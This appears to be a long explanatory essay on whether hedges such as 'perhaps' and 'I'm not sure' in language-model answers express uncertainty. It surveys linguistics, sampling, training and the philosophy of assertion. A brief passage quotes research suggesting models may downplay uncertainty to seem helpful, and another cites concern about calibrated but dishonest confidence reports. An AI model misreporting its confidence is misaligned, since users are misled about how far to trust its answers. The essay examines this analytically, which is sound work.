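# Do hedging words in a language model's output express uncertainty?

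## Hedging words and how a language model produces them

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such programs, and their answers often contain words that soften a claim. Someone who asks in what year New Mexico became a state of the United States might get any of these replies:

- "Perhaps it was 1912."
- "It is likely that it was 1912."
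- "I'm not sure, but it was 1912."

All three give the right year and differ from the flat answer "It was 1912" only in the words around the date. Many researchers treat those words as the model's way of expressing uncertainty, which they call "verbalised uncertainty". Critics reply that a program has no doubts to express, and that the term implies it has a human state of mind. The disagreement is partly about what such words do when people use them and partly about how a program comes to produce them.

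### The linguists' classes

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "perhaps" or "I think". A booster is one that strengthens a claim, such as "certainly" or "I am sure that". In some papers, the terms are "weakener" and "strengthener". Linguists use the wider term "epistemic marker" for hedges, boosters and phrases that name a source, such as "Wikipedia says". Part of the dispute is whether that term also implies a speaker who knows or doubts something.

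Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, the founding text on the subject, defined hedges as words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He was writing mainly about categories with blurred edges rather than doubt. A robin is clearly a bird, a penguin is a less typical one, and a bat hardly counts. "A penguin is sort of a bird" is therefore true or close to true, while "A robin is sort of a bird" is false, because a robin is fully a bird. Lakoff modelled this with fuzzy set theory, in which a thing belongs to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. On his rough figures, a man of 5 feet 7 inches is tall to degree 0.3 and very tall to degree 0.1. Because "very" changes the degree, he listed it as a hedge, although most later writers would call it a booster. He mentions only late in the article, crediting the linguist Robin Lakoff, that "I suppose that Harry is coming" is a hedged assertion.

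Later work made that aside its main subject. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, studied doctors talking to one another in a paediatric intensive-care unit and distinguished two kinds of fuzziness. Their examples are given in *Hedging*, a survey from Viadrina, a German university. An approximator changes the content of a claim, so "His feet were sort of blue" describes a different colour from "His feet were blue". A shield, such as "I think" in "I think his feet were blue", changes how committed the speaker is to the claim without changing its content.

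To see the difference, suppose New Mexico had joined the Union in 1913. "It was around 1912" would still be true, but "Perhaps it was 1912" would have suggested the wrong year, even though the speaker didn't fully commit to it. By this distinction, the three replies about New Mexico all contain shields.

Phrases that name a source are harder to classify. *You might think about slightly revising the title* (2023), a study of hedges in peer tutoring, counts "The doctor wants you to stop smoking" as a shield because the speaker attributes the claim to someone else. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) put such phrases in a separate class, evidential markers, because they may strengthen a claim ("According to Wikipedia") or weaken it ("I heard"). Zhou and colleagues also set apart verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true.

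Real sentences do not always fit this division. Viadrina agrees with Skelton, who thought it held only in the abstract and described sentences on a page better than language in use. The survey adds that no word is inherently a hedge, so nobody can draw up a complete list. The philosopher van Elswyk, in *Hedging in discourse*, shows why with pairs of questions. In reply to "Which plant wilted?", the sentence "I think that the monstera wilted" is hedged because it offers the monstera as the answer with less than full backing. In reply to "Do you think that the monstera wilted?", the same sentence is a straight answer about the speaker's opinion. Similarly, "It is likely that it was 1912" is hedged when the question was about the year, but not when it was about how likely 1912 is. A program that counts hedges by searching for words will miss this difference.

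In Van Elswyk's examples, "I don't know. But I think the monstera wilted" is ordinary English, whereas "I don't know. But the monstera wilted" sounds like a contradiction. According to him, a bare statement signals that the speaker knows, and a hedge cancels that signal. The third reply, "I'm not sure, but it was 1912", comes oddly close to the contradictory pattern because it expresses doubt and then gives a date without a hedge. It is also the only one of the three replies that uses "I", since the other two hedge with "perhaps" and "it is likely", which don't mention a speaker.

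### Why people hedge, and what listeners make of it

People hedge for reasons other than doubt, so a hedge is not always good evidence of doubt. An employee who has found a plain mistake in a manager's figures may still write "You might have misread this column." In their research review, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) report that people hedge more towards someone of higher status, such as a manager, teacher or parent, and when the consequences are serious, as with a poor financial decision. People also hedge for fear of blame, since, as Viadrina points out, a speaker who has hedged can say afterwards that the claim was only tentative. The review also cites Holmes, who found that women often used hedges to show solidarity with a listener rather than to convey uncertainty.

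Differences within academic prose suggest how much hedging depends on convention. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, reports an average of 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words in 56 research articles from eight disciplines. The rate was 20.0 in marketing and 18.5 in philosophy, but 9.6 in physics and 8.2 in electrical engineering. In a separate comparison, articles contained almost three times as many hedges as university textbooks in the same subjects.

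Some of the philosophers' extra caution is justified, according to Hyland, because researchers in the softer fields have less control over their variables. But they also write for readers who share fewer of their assumptions and need more persuading, so the difference in hedging doesn't show that philosophers are twice as unsure as physicists. A hedge in a research article can state a claim as exactly as the evidence allows, protect the author if the claim later proves wrong, or leave the reader room to disagree. Hyland concedes that it is often impossible to tell which purpose a hedge serves in a given sentence.

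Hedging is still linked to doubt for a reason. Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* notes that people in some settings hedge every fifteen seconds, and argues that self-protection cannot be the purpose of hedging. If hedges only protected the speaker, listeners would gain nothing from them. They would have reason to suspect deceit and would stop treating hedged statements as information, and then speakers would have no use for hedges either. In his view, hedging persists because it warns listeners of the risk that comes with the speaker's grounds falling short of knowledge. This is a good argument about why hedges exist, but it establishes much less about any single hedge. Van Elswyk himself allows that someone might hedge every sentence just to mock a friend who does.

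Listeners disagree about how much doubt a given word conveys. Ulmer and colleagues report, from one study of how people interpret "possible" and another of how they use it, that the word covers probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A doctor who calls a side effect possible could mean one patient in five while the patient hears four in five, without either of them misusing the word. People also took "possible" to mean a higher chance when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia, although the two were equally common.

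Earlier studies found that whole populations agree on the numbers behind hedging words, although individuals are less consistent. Building on those findings, Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ten language models to put numbers on another speaker's uncertainty. Seven did so in a human-like way. However, the models' numbers shifted with whether the speaker's statement was true, which ought to make no difference to what the speaker meant.

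### From context to next word

A language model produces "perhaps" by the same procedure as every other word in its answer. The procedure runs in a loop and works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

1. The program takes the context: the user's question, any instructions from the company that runs the system, and whatever the model has written so far.
2. A neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, turns that context into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These are the token probabilities.
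3. The program draws one token at random, in proportion to those probabilities. This step is called sampling.
4. It adds the token to the context and starts again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

This example uses invented probabilities for the first token of the answer to the New Mexico question: 60% for "It", 25% for "Perhaps" and 15% for "I". The program picks a random number between 0 and 1. A number up to 0.60 gives "It", one from there to 0.85 gives "Perhaps", and anything higher gives "I". If the number is 0.41 on one run and 0.73 on the next, the first answer begins with "It" and the second with "Perhaps". The question, the network and the probabilities are the same both times, so the difference comes only from the random number.

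The process then repeats for the next word. After "It", the network might assign 90% to "was", which leads to the flat answer, and 10% to "is", which leads to "It is likely that it was 1912". The flat form then appears in 54 runs out of 100 (0.60 × 0.90) and the "likely" form in 6. The model draws the year in a separate step. "1912" might have a probability of 80% after "It was" and 70% after "Perhaps it was".

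So the model computes the chance of writing "Perhaps" (25%) and the chance of writing "1912" after it (70%) in separate steps, and nothing in the loop makes "Perhaps" more likely when the date is less certain. A network could give "Perhaps" a 25% chance before a date it almost never gets wrong, and a 1% chance before one it gets wrong about half the time. If some model does hedge more when it is less certain of the date, that is a result of its training.

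A hedge can also change the answer that follows it. In "Perhaps it was 1912", the program prints the hedge before it draws the year, so the hedge is part of the context for that draw. (Only experiments can settle whether the network's internal workings already reflect the year when the hedge is printed.) Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of phrases expressing certainty or doubt by adding them to the prompt themselves. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered 42% of a set of trivia questions correctly when the prompt ended with "I'm certain it's", and 56% when it ended with "I would need to double check but maybe it's".

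Whoever runs the system can also change how often hedges appear without touching the network. A setting called temperature, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p′(token) = p(token)^(1/T) ÷ the sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Lower values favour the front-runner, and at 0 the program simply takes the most probable token every time. With the invented numbers from above:

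| First token | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | 60% | 81% | 100% |
| "Perhaps" | 25% | 14% | 0% |
| "I" | 15% | 5% | 0% |

At temperature 0 the answer never begins with "Perhaps", even though the network assigns that word a probability of one in four. Zhou and colleagues ran most of their models at temperature 1 and GPT-4 at 0, and this difference alone could change how many answers open with a hedge. Newer systems that write out long reasoning before they answer use the same loop, with the reasoning as extra context.

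### Three stages of training

In a real model, the figure corresponding to the invented 25% comes from training, the repeated adjustment of the network's parameters. Developers commonly train a model in three stages, and each can change the figure.

In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. If one in four replies to a certain kind of question opens with "Perhaps", the best prediction gives that word a probability of 25%. Some of the people who wrote those replies had doubts, some were being modest in front of an expert, and some were following the manners of an internet forum. These motives affect training only to the extent that the surrounding text reveals them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may for this reason be mimicking the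 usage they were exposed to.

The next stage is instruction tuning. A network that has only been pretrained may well continue a question with more questions, as a quiz sheet would, so developers train it further on requests paired with good answers written by people or other models. The phrase "I'm not sure" becomes more probable where facts are obscure if the sample answers use it there, and rarer everywhere if they never hedge.

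The third stage is learning from human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In the classic version, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. The model will hedge more or less depending on whether raters prefer caution or a confident tone, and the facts it has learned need not change.

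A finished model may hedge a great deal or hardly at all. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from snippets. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time and used phrases such as "it appears" in 7.5% of its responses. Today's models may do better or worse, but the test shows that a finished product can often be wrong and rarely hedge.

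A reader who sees "Perhaps it was 1912" might therefore learn something about the model, something about the answer, or only something about the text the model learned from. Something in the network may differ between the dates it tends to get right and the dates it tends to get wrong, and that difference may have raised the probability of "Perhaps". Or hedged answers may be wrong more often than unhedged ones, which would make the word a useful warning whatever happens inside the network. Or people may simply write "perhaps" in replies of that kind, and the model has reproduced their habit.

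## What the labels claim: a class of words, a meaning or a state of mind

A researcher who calls "perhaps" an epistemic marker may be making a claim about which words appear in a text, what "perhaps" means in English, or the state of mind of whatever produced it. These claims need different evidence. A word search can show that an answer contains "perhaps", and a dictionary can show that the word commits a speaker to less than a flat statement does. The word has that meaning even if a random-number generator produced it, so neither the search nor the dictionary can show that a model was unsure when it wrote "Perhaps it was 1912".

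### One term, three uses

The barest use of the term is in counting. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four language models 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Each model returned a verdict on who was at fault and a paragraph of explanation. To measure how tentative an explanation sounded, the researchers searched it for words from two lists. One list included "clearly", "obviously", "definitely" and "certainly", and the other "seems", "appears", "perhaps" and "possibly". They then computed a score:

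net epistemic stance = (number of confidence words − number of uncertainty words) per 100 words

An explanation of 150 words with one "clearly" and four words from the uncertainty list would score −2. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the score as "the degree of confidence or tentativeness with which a model presents its judgment". This description is careful because it covers only presentation, and a newsreader can present a story confidently without having any opinion about it. The researchers still had to consider meaning when they drew up the lists, because they kept only words that reliably signalled stance in their material, and matching spellings can't identify those words.

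*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), a study of decision-making by language models, examines the meaning of hedging phrases by mapping each phrase to the probability that a model assigned to it. All the models placed "almost certain", "highly likely" and "very likely" near the top, and phrases of low certainty much lower. The numbers differed from model to model, but the order was stable and roughly matched human judgments. Ranking the phrases this way is not evidence of doubt, since a translator of weather forecasts also has to know that "very likely" is stronger than "possible", whatever she thinks about tomorrow's weather.

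Other papers treat a hedge as a sign of the model's state. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), which examined ChatGPT's answers to short stories about social situations, says that words such as "maybe" may show that "the model is not entirely sure" of its response. The researchers borrow a definition from linguists, who wrote of "the speaker's assessment of probability and predictability", and apply it to ChatGPT without asking whether the program assesses anything. They also fear that heavily hedged answers are of little use to autistic people who want to practise reading social situations, which could be true even if nothing in the model is unsure.

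Zhou and colleagues describe their subject in similar terms, as "what LMs think they know", but that phrase doesn't commit them to the view that models have doubts. The same abstract ends by contrasting mimicry with "truly reflecting epistemic uncertainty", and suggests that models may only be mimicking. The markers in their experiments also came from the researchers' own prompts, so "epistemic marker" there cannot mean a sign of the model's doubt.

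A single study can use a label in more than one of these senses. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), the main prompt instructs a model to "convey your uncertainty level linguistically", which assumes it has one. Another prompt adds that the model has privileged access to its internal signals of uncertainty. A second program then extracts the markers from the answers and merges those with essentially the same form, a step that concerns only wording. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) uses markers "to represent the confidence of the responses" and concludes that models "do not truly understand epistemic markers". Both statements can be true only if "confidence" here means something a model can have without understanding the words for it.

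### The critics' argument

Critics object to the claim about the model's state. Their argument has five premises:

1. To call a hedge "verbalised uncertainty" or an "epistemic marker" is to claim that it expresses the model's uncertainty.
2. A hedge expresses its producer's uncertainty only if the producer is in a state of uncertainty and that state helps to produce the hedge.
3. Language models have no such state.
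4. If they do have one, it does not help to produce their hedges.
5. Accepting the label misleads researchers and users.

The first four premises are meant to show that the label is false, but critics need only premises 1 and 2 and either premise 3 or premise 4. Premise 3 describes a model that has no doubts, like a tape recording of the words "I'm not sure". Premise 4 describes a model like a man who says "perhaps" in every sentence out of habit. He may have plenty of doubts, but they aren't why he says the word. A defender of the label who accepts premises 1 and 2 therefore needs evidence both that something in the network amounts to uncertainty and that it makes hedges more likely.

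Defenders of the label can also reject an earlier premise. Premise 1 is false if the label only sorts words into classes, and in that case they don't need to look inside a network to defend the label. Premise 2 is false if a sentence can express uncertainty even when whatever produced it isn't unsure.

Premise 5 needs its own evidence, because a false description doesn't always mislead and a true one sometimes does. Astronomers talk about sunrise without misleading anyone about what moves, but "the model has a state that works like uncertainty" could be true and still mislead readers if they take it to mean that the model worries. A milder criticism, which doesn't rely on premises 3 and 4, is that nobody has yet shown that the states exist and produce hedges. That would make the label unsupported rather than false.

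The wording of the labels gives premise 1 some support, but the amount varies by label. "Verbalised uncertainty" suggests that the uncertainty existed before the words. "Marker" suggests less, because a word can mark a sentence as tentative. "Express" can refer to a state of mind, as when a face expresses grief, or only to a meaning, as when a fraction expresses a ratio. Which reading fits depends largely on the verb's subject. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts ChatGPT as an agent. They doubt that grammar alone causes anthropomorphism, by which they mean any attribution of human-like properties to something non-human, warranted or not, but they think it can strengthen the habit. "The model expresses uncertainty" also casts the model as an agent.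 "The sentence expresses uncertainty" is much safer, since it can simply report what the sentence means.

### Whether researchers mean it literally

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that when researchers attribute confidence to a model, they generally mean literally that it has a credence, a mental state consisting of a degree of belief in a proposition. Keeling and Street treat whether models actually have credences as a separate question, and find the evidence on it inconclusive.

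Keeling and Street note that a statement like "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" appears to describe a fact about the model, and they think a reader should take it that way unless there is reason not to. Researchers also support such statements with measurements, which suggests to Keeling and Street that the researchers think there is a fact to be right or wrong about.

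Keeling and Street then consider two ways in which the statement might be shorthand for something that doesn't involve a mind. One is that it might be about token probabilities. They reply that this translation works only for claims about text, such as the claim that "Fincher" follows "David". Researchers attribute to models confidence in claims about the world, such as who directed a film, and these are not claims about the next token.

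The statement might instead be about a probability that researchers can elicit from the model, whether or not it matches any belief. An engineer who wants to flag bad answers doesn't need the model to have credences. The figure "80%" is useful for this if 80% of the answers that come with it are correct. Keeling and Street grant that many of the measuring techniques come from practical projects of this kind, but they point out that the people who developed them usually say their aim is honesty, including honesty about the model's own internal state. They quote Lin and colleagues, who warned in 2022 that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual", and who thought this was compatible with a kind of dishonesty. The warning makes sense only if a model can give a useful number that differs from its own confidence.

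Keeling and Street add that the researchers seem to mean confidence in the ordinary human sense. For example, they quote Ye and colleagues (2024), who compare models to students in an exam who choose the same answer with different degrees of uncertainty.

The argument from honesty is the strongest part of the case. For authors who worry that a model might report a confidence other than its own, the literal reading is hard to avoid. The argument from measurement is much weaker, because people also measure things that they have defined without any reference to a mind. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study contains a good example. Besides counting hedges, they put each of 200 dilemmas to each model 15 times and recorded how the answers fell into five verdict categories. They took their measure of "uncertainty" from the spread of those verdicts:

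NE = −(1 ÷ log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

NE stands for normalised entropy, K is the number of categories (here five), and pₖ is the share of the 15 answers that fell into category k. If all 15 verdicts agree, NE is 0. If 12 answers blame the narrator and three blame the other party, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and NE is about 0.31. An even spread over all five verdicts gives 1. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek V3 0.157, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva report as "higher uncertainty" for DeepSeek. They can be right or wrong about that figure, but it does not measure a credence.

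This is an operational definition, which defines a term by the procedure used to measure it. Researchers who define "uncertainty" this way can reject premise 1 for their own papers. One of the quotations Keeling and Street use also seems closer to an operational definition than to their reading of it. Lampinen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the probability of the top answers "can be interpreted as a kind of confidence measure", which sounds like a proposal for using a number. Keeling and Street allow that some researchers speak non-literally. Their claim is about what is generally true, and they support it with quotations rather than a survey of the literature.

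Their case also needs an extra step before it applies to hedges. They discuss asking a model for a rating, comparing its answers over many runs, and reading off token probabilities. None of these techniques involves the model writing "perhaps" in the middle of an answer. The argument from honesty applies when researchers ask whether hedges match the model's own confidence, as in the title *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, but not when they only count hedges.

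Words for mental acts can lose that sense in technical use. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025), a guide for researchers who talk to journalists, traces "learn", as in machine learning, to a 1959 paper by Arthur Samuel on programs that played checkers. Researchers widely use "learn", "predict" and "read" without implying thought, although the public may take them to imply it. Researchers still disagree about using "understand", "reason" and "think". People widely use "hallucinate" for false output but have not agreed on a precise meaning.

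"Uncertainty" is easier to defend as a technical term than most of these words. A laboratory may report a temperature with an uncertainty of half a degree without attributing doubt to the thermometer. "Not entirely sure" and "think they know" have no such technical sense. An author who defines uncertainty as a spread of answers and later writes that the model was unsure has switched from describing the answers to describing a state of mind, perhaps without noticing.

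Ulmer and colleagues warn that chat interfaces tempt people to ascribe human traits, emotions and agency to models. But they write in the same review that models "might downplay their uncertainty to increase perceived helpfulness", which attributes to the model both a doubt and a motive for hiding it. They could have reported the same finding without either by saying that training on human preferences pushes answers towards a confident tone, probably because raters find confident answers more helpful.

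### How common human-like wording is

Slips of this kind are hard to count, but Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, have measured something close to them in more than 200,000 research abstracts. They used AnthroScore, a measure that Cheng and others had published the year before. A program takes a sentence about a "model", "system" or "network", hides that word, and asks RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, how well different pronouns would fill the gap:

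A = log [ (P("he") + P("she")) ÷ P("it") ]

Suppose, with invented figures, that RoBERTa assigns "he" a probability of 20%, "she" 10% and "it" 5% in the sentence "The ___ is unsure of the answer". The human pronouns are together six times as probable as "it", so the score is about 1.8. For "We evaluate the ___ on ten datasets", it might assign the two human pronouns a combined 1% and "it" 40%, for a score of about −3.7. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scored above zero.

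| Abstracts | Period | Share at start | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-science preprints (158,847) | January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Of these, papers on large language models | January 2023 to December 2024 | over 40% | 48% |
| ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics (41,836) | 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |

An abstract on language models counts toward the 48% if it has at least one sentence in which a human pronoun would fit. Many technical sentences pass that test, so the figure does not show that 48% of abstracts credit the models with minds. The verbs most typical of these sentences include "understand", "mislead" and "hallucinate", but also "train", "prompt" and "require". Because one sentence is enough, longer abstracts have more chances to qualify. The study does not separately count "uncertain", "confident" or any other word in the dispute over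 hedges.

The growth is harder to explain away, since Ibrahim and Cheng applied the same test throughout each period. A shift in topics probably accounts for some of it, because papers on language models score higher and have become more common. But the share also rose among the papers on language models alone. (The 11% for 2022 and the 34% for January 2023 come from different collections, so they do not show a sudden jump.)

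Within the ACL Anthology, the rate was highest in work on interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems, and lowest in older branches such as syntax, semantics, and discourse and pragmatics. Linguists have traditionally studied hedges as part of pragmatics, so the vocabulary of epistemic markers seems to have moved from a field that rarely describes systems in human terms to fields that do so more often.

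Ibrahim and Cheng do not want to ban such language. They credit human comparisons with inspiring useful techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They also think that familiar words help researchers explain systems to policymakers and the public. But they object that the field relies on the comparison so heavily that it neglects other approaches. They give the example of "sycophancy", the name for answers that flatter or agree with the user too readily. Because the word describes a human failing, it suggests the kind of remedy one would try with a person, such as encouraging the model, in a prompt, to be independent.

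A close parallel in the study of hedges is a prompt that assures a model it has privileged access to its own uncertainty. Such a prompt is an obvious thing to try if a badly placed hedge is a failure of introspection. It is less obvious if the hedge is a habit picked up from training text, because researchers would then examine that text first. This gives premise 5 some support as it applies to researchers, but Ibrahim and Cheng argue from examples and don't measure how much research the human comparison has prevented. A prompt inspired by a mistaken picture of the model could also still improve its hedges.

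### What critics advise, and what developers write

The best-known advice on wording comes from Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and his main example contains a hedge. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob answers, "I think it's Burundi". He is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, a simple system built on a language model, and BOT replies that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Alice might then say that both Bob and BOT knew the answer.

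Shanahan accepts this as casual talk. People say "My phone thinks we're in the car park", and it does no harm because nobody tries to reason with the phone. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in calling this the intentional stance, which means treating something as if it were a rational agent to make sense of what it does. With chat systems, though, people can easily forget the "as if". Bob knows who is asking and what she wants to find out, and he can check an atlas, whereas BOT generates words that are likely to follow the question. So Shanahan advises researchers to keep reminding themselves how the systems work before they use words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks".

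The same contrast would hold if BOT had answered "I think it's Burundi". The words would match Bob's exactly, but Alice could ask Bob why he hesitated and expect him to check the answer.

Shanahan's position also reveals a gap in Keeling and Street's argument. They reject two kinds of shorthand, one for token probabilities and one for elicited probabilities, but talk in the intentional stance is neither. A researcher might call a model unsure in the way a driver calls the satnav confused, without having a definition in mind or believing that the satnav is confused. Keeling and Street could reply that researchers who run experiments to find out whether a model is honest about its confidence have gone beyond a figure of speech. That is a good reply for those researchers, but it is less convincing for a passing remark in an abstract.

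In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that when he writes that models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for them where it would be for a person. He was not claiming, as some readers thought, that a next-word predictor cannot have beliefs, so critics can't cite him in support of premise 3. He is most cautious about using the word for the bare network, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, and less cautious for a chat system, which at least behaves in some way. He is less cautious again for systems that take in images, retrieve web pages or run code, and even less so for a robot that can look into a pot and report whether it is full.

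Chat systems that search the web are already some way along this scale. Suppose one looks up a museum's opening hours, finds conflicting hours on two pages, and writes "It may be closed on Mondays". The hedge follows from that conflict and might disappear if a third page settled the matter. The word "uncertain" fits this system better than it fits BOT, but it still may not fit well, since the system could have written the same sentence without opening either page.

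In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) ask the field to stop using the terms "reasoning traces" and "thinking traces", which many researchers apply to the text that newer models generate before they give an answer. These names imply that the text resembles the steps a person would take and lets users see how the model reached its answer. Kambhampati and colleagues call this a dangerous metaphor that confuses people about what models are and how to use them, and leads to questionable research.

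Their objection also applies to hedges, because the label "expression of uncertainty" presents output as a view of what lies behind it. Hedges also occur in the intermediate text, where they can make a model seem to hesitate and reconsider. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people read 100 such texts for signs that the model had checked its conclusion. The instructions included a separate category for weak checking, defined as surface hedging without real reconsideration. The readers agreed on the quality of the checking in 89.5% of cases. So people can often tell a hedge that leads to reconsideration from one that doesn't, though these readers were judging the text and not the process that produced it.

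Researchers can keep the term "epistemic marker", since they need some name for the words they count. A more practical rule than dropping it comes from Jiří Milička, a linguist at Charles University in Prague. In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024), he accepts shorthand that describes models in human terms, as long as authors can always translate it into literal terms. He applies the rule to the title of one of his own papers, in which language models "downplay their cognitive abilities" to fit a persona. He translates this to mean that people can use the models to simulate characters with various cognitive abilities.

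By this test, "the model was uncertain about 12 dilemmas" is acceptable if it means that the model's verdicts varied on those 12. "The model knew that it was unsure" fails unless the author can say what "knew" means here. Milička applies the rule only to the model itself and is less strict about the characters it simulates, whose behaviour human terms can help to predict. On his view, "I'm not sure" might belong to the character of a helpful assistant, much as the hesitations in *Hamlet* belong to Hamlet.

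Wilson recommends that researchers talking with the public explain what a mental term means in context, or replace it with a plainer one where they can. He advises against correcting every metaphor, because people also talk about lamps and umbrellas in human terms. He suggests acknowledging that the shorthand is natural and then explaining what the technology can't do. Freire and colleagues also think that not every psychological description of an AI system is a mistake, and want each one judged against evidence for the capacity it describes.

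In some published texts, by contrast, developers have written in the language of belief on their models' behalf. Anthropic's 2024 account of the character it wanted for its model Claude, which Ibrahim and Cheng quote, includes a sentence in Claude's voice that contains both "I think", about what people want to hear, and "I believe it's important to always strive to tell the truth".

Training on such text can make hedges less informative. Discussing signs of discomfort, Ibrahim and Cheng write that developers train models towards human-like traits, and researchers then look for those traits in the output as evidence of internal states. They consider it unclear whether the signs reflect an internal state or only the training. The same problem applies to hedges, because if training has taught a model to write "I'm not sure" about obscure facts, the phrase is not independent evidence that the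 model is unsure about them.

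## Whether a hedge needs a speaker who is unsure

The critics' second premise is that a hedge expresses its producer's uncertainty only if the producer is unsure and hedges for that reason. Whether this is true depends on what words like "perhaps" and "I think" do. They might report the speaker's state of mind, express it without reporting it, or weaken the speaker's commitment to a claim.

### Three accounts of "I think"

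On the first account, "I think it was 1912" is a statement about the speaker. It is true if she thinks so, even if the year was 1910. "Perhaps it was 1912" is also about her, and means that nothing she knows rules out 1912. People can make false reports about themselves, so a speaker can say either sentence without being unsure. But such a report must be about someone, so if a chatbot has no thoughts, its "I think it was 1912" is false even if the year is right.

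Ordinary conversation counts against this account. Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, imagine that someone asks who left the party and hears, "Jane probably left the party." A third person can object, "That's false. Only Jack left the party." The objection is about who left, and it would be irrelevant if the answer were a report on the speaker's state of mind. *Observations on embedding verbs, evidentiality, and presupposition* describes a similar pattern for verbs such as "think" and "hear". The clause after the verb often carries the main point, while the verb indicates the claim's source and reliability.

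The philosopher Seth Yalcin raised a different problem in *Epistemic Modals* (2007). People can easily suppose that it is raining and that they don't know it, but they struggle to suppose that it is raining and that it might not be raining. If "it might not be raining" only meant that the speaker doesn't know whether it is raining, the second supposition should be as easy as the first. Yalcin later defended the view that "it might be raining" expresses, but does not describe, a state of mind that leaves open the possibility of rain.

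This second account has different requirements for different kinds of expression. A wince expresses pain only if pain causes it, so an actor's wince is an imitation. But a shop assistant who says "thank you" expresses thanks even if she feels no gratitude, because that is what the phrase is for. Premise 2 is true if a hedge is like a wince, but if it is like "thank you", it can express uncertainty that its producer doesn't have.

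The third account starts from Urmson's *Parenthetical verbs* (1952), which the blogger Speranza reworks with his own comments in *grice and urmson 27* (2012). Verbs such as "suppose" can go at the start, middle or end of a sentence, as in "Your house is, I suppose, very old." Used this way, they signal how to take the statement and don't describe the speaker's mind. A wartime messenger who tells a mother, "I regret that your son is dead," may feel nothing, having brought the same news to many families. He isn't a hypocrite, because "I regret" only marks the news as sad. In the same way, "I think" marks a claim as one to treat with caution. "Know", "believe", "suspect" and "guess" form a scale from strong evidence to weak. Koev's *Parentheticality, assertion strength, and discourse* likewise holds that such insertions change how strongly a speaker asserts the main clause.

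Benton and van Elswyk develop this into an account of responsibility. They argue that a speaker who hedges withholds the usual signal that she knows, presents herself as being in a weaker position, such as believing or guessing, and takes on less responsibility for the claim's truth. They call this the responsibility–position link. It requires a speaker who can present herself as being in some position, whether or not she is actually in it, and whom others can hold to what she presents.

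Some philosophers define assertion as a commitment to defend a claim, without reference to what the speaker knows or believes. Benton and van Elswyk doubt that such theories can explain hedging. On these theories, presenting oneself as believing the claim is only a side effect of asserting it, so a hedge would change the side effect and leave the commitment as strong as before. But hedges plainly weaken the commitment. If Benton and van Elswyk are right, any explanation of hedges must mention states of mind, but the relevant state is the one the speaker presents rather than the one she is in.

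### Four hard cases

The employee who writes "You might have misread this column" about her manager's plain mistake has no doubt that he made it. Her hedge still does what a hedge should do, since it avoids flatly accusing him and lets him check for himself. It would be fake if hedges expressed doubt the way winces express pain. In Benton and van Elswyk's terms, she presents herself as not quite knowing. Adding "indeed, I know you did" would spoil the effect, much as they find it odd to say, "Jane left the party, perhaps; indeed, I know this."

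An actor who says "I'm not sure" on stage may also have no doubts, but he isn't hedging. Speranza lists acting and reciting among the situations in which a speaker makes no claim to truth, so the actor has no commitment for the words to weaken. The character may be hedging, and the audience may wonder what the character is unsure about.

A parrot that says "maybe" is not hedging, even if it is unsure whether the cat is in the room. It says the word because it has heard people say it. The word keeps its English meaning and may fit the situation, but the parrot has made no claim that the word could weaken, so nobody could fault it for being too cautious.

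A weather display that prints "Rain likely" has no doubts, but unlike the parrot, it gives people information they rely on. People complain to the weather service, which is responsible for the forecast. On Van Elswyk's theory, a hedge can signal the position of the speaker or of someone else, so the display can signal the forecasters' caution without having any itself. "Rain likely" may not even be a hedge, since it directly answers someone who wants to know the chance of rain, and a forecaster who has calculated a 70% chance may be quite certain of that figure.

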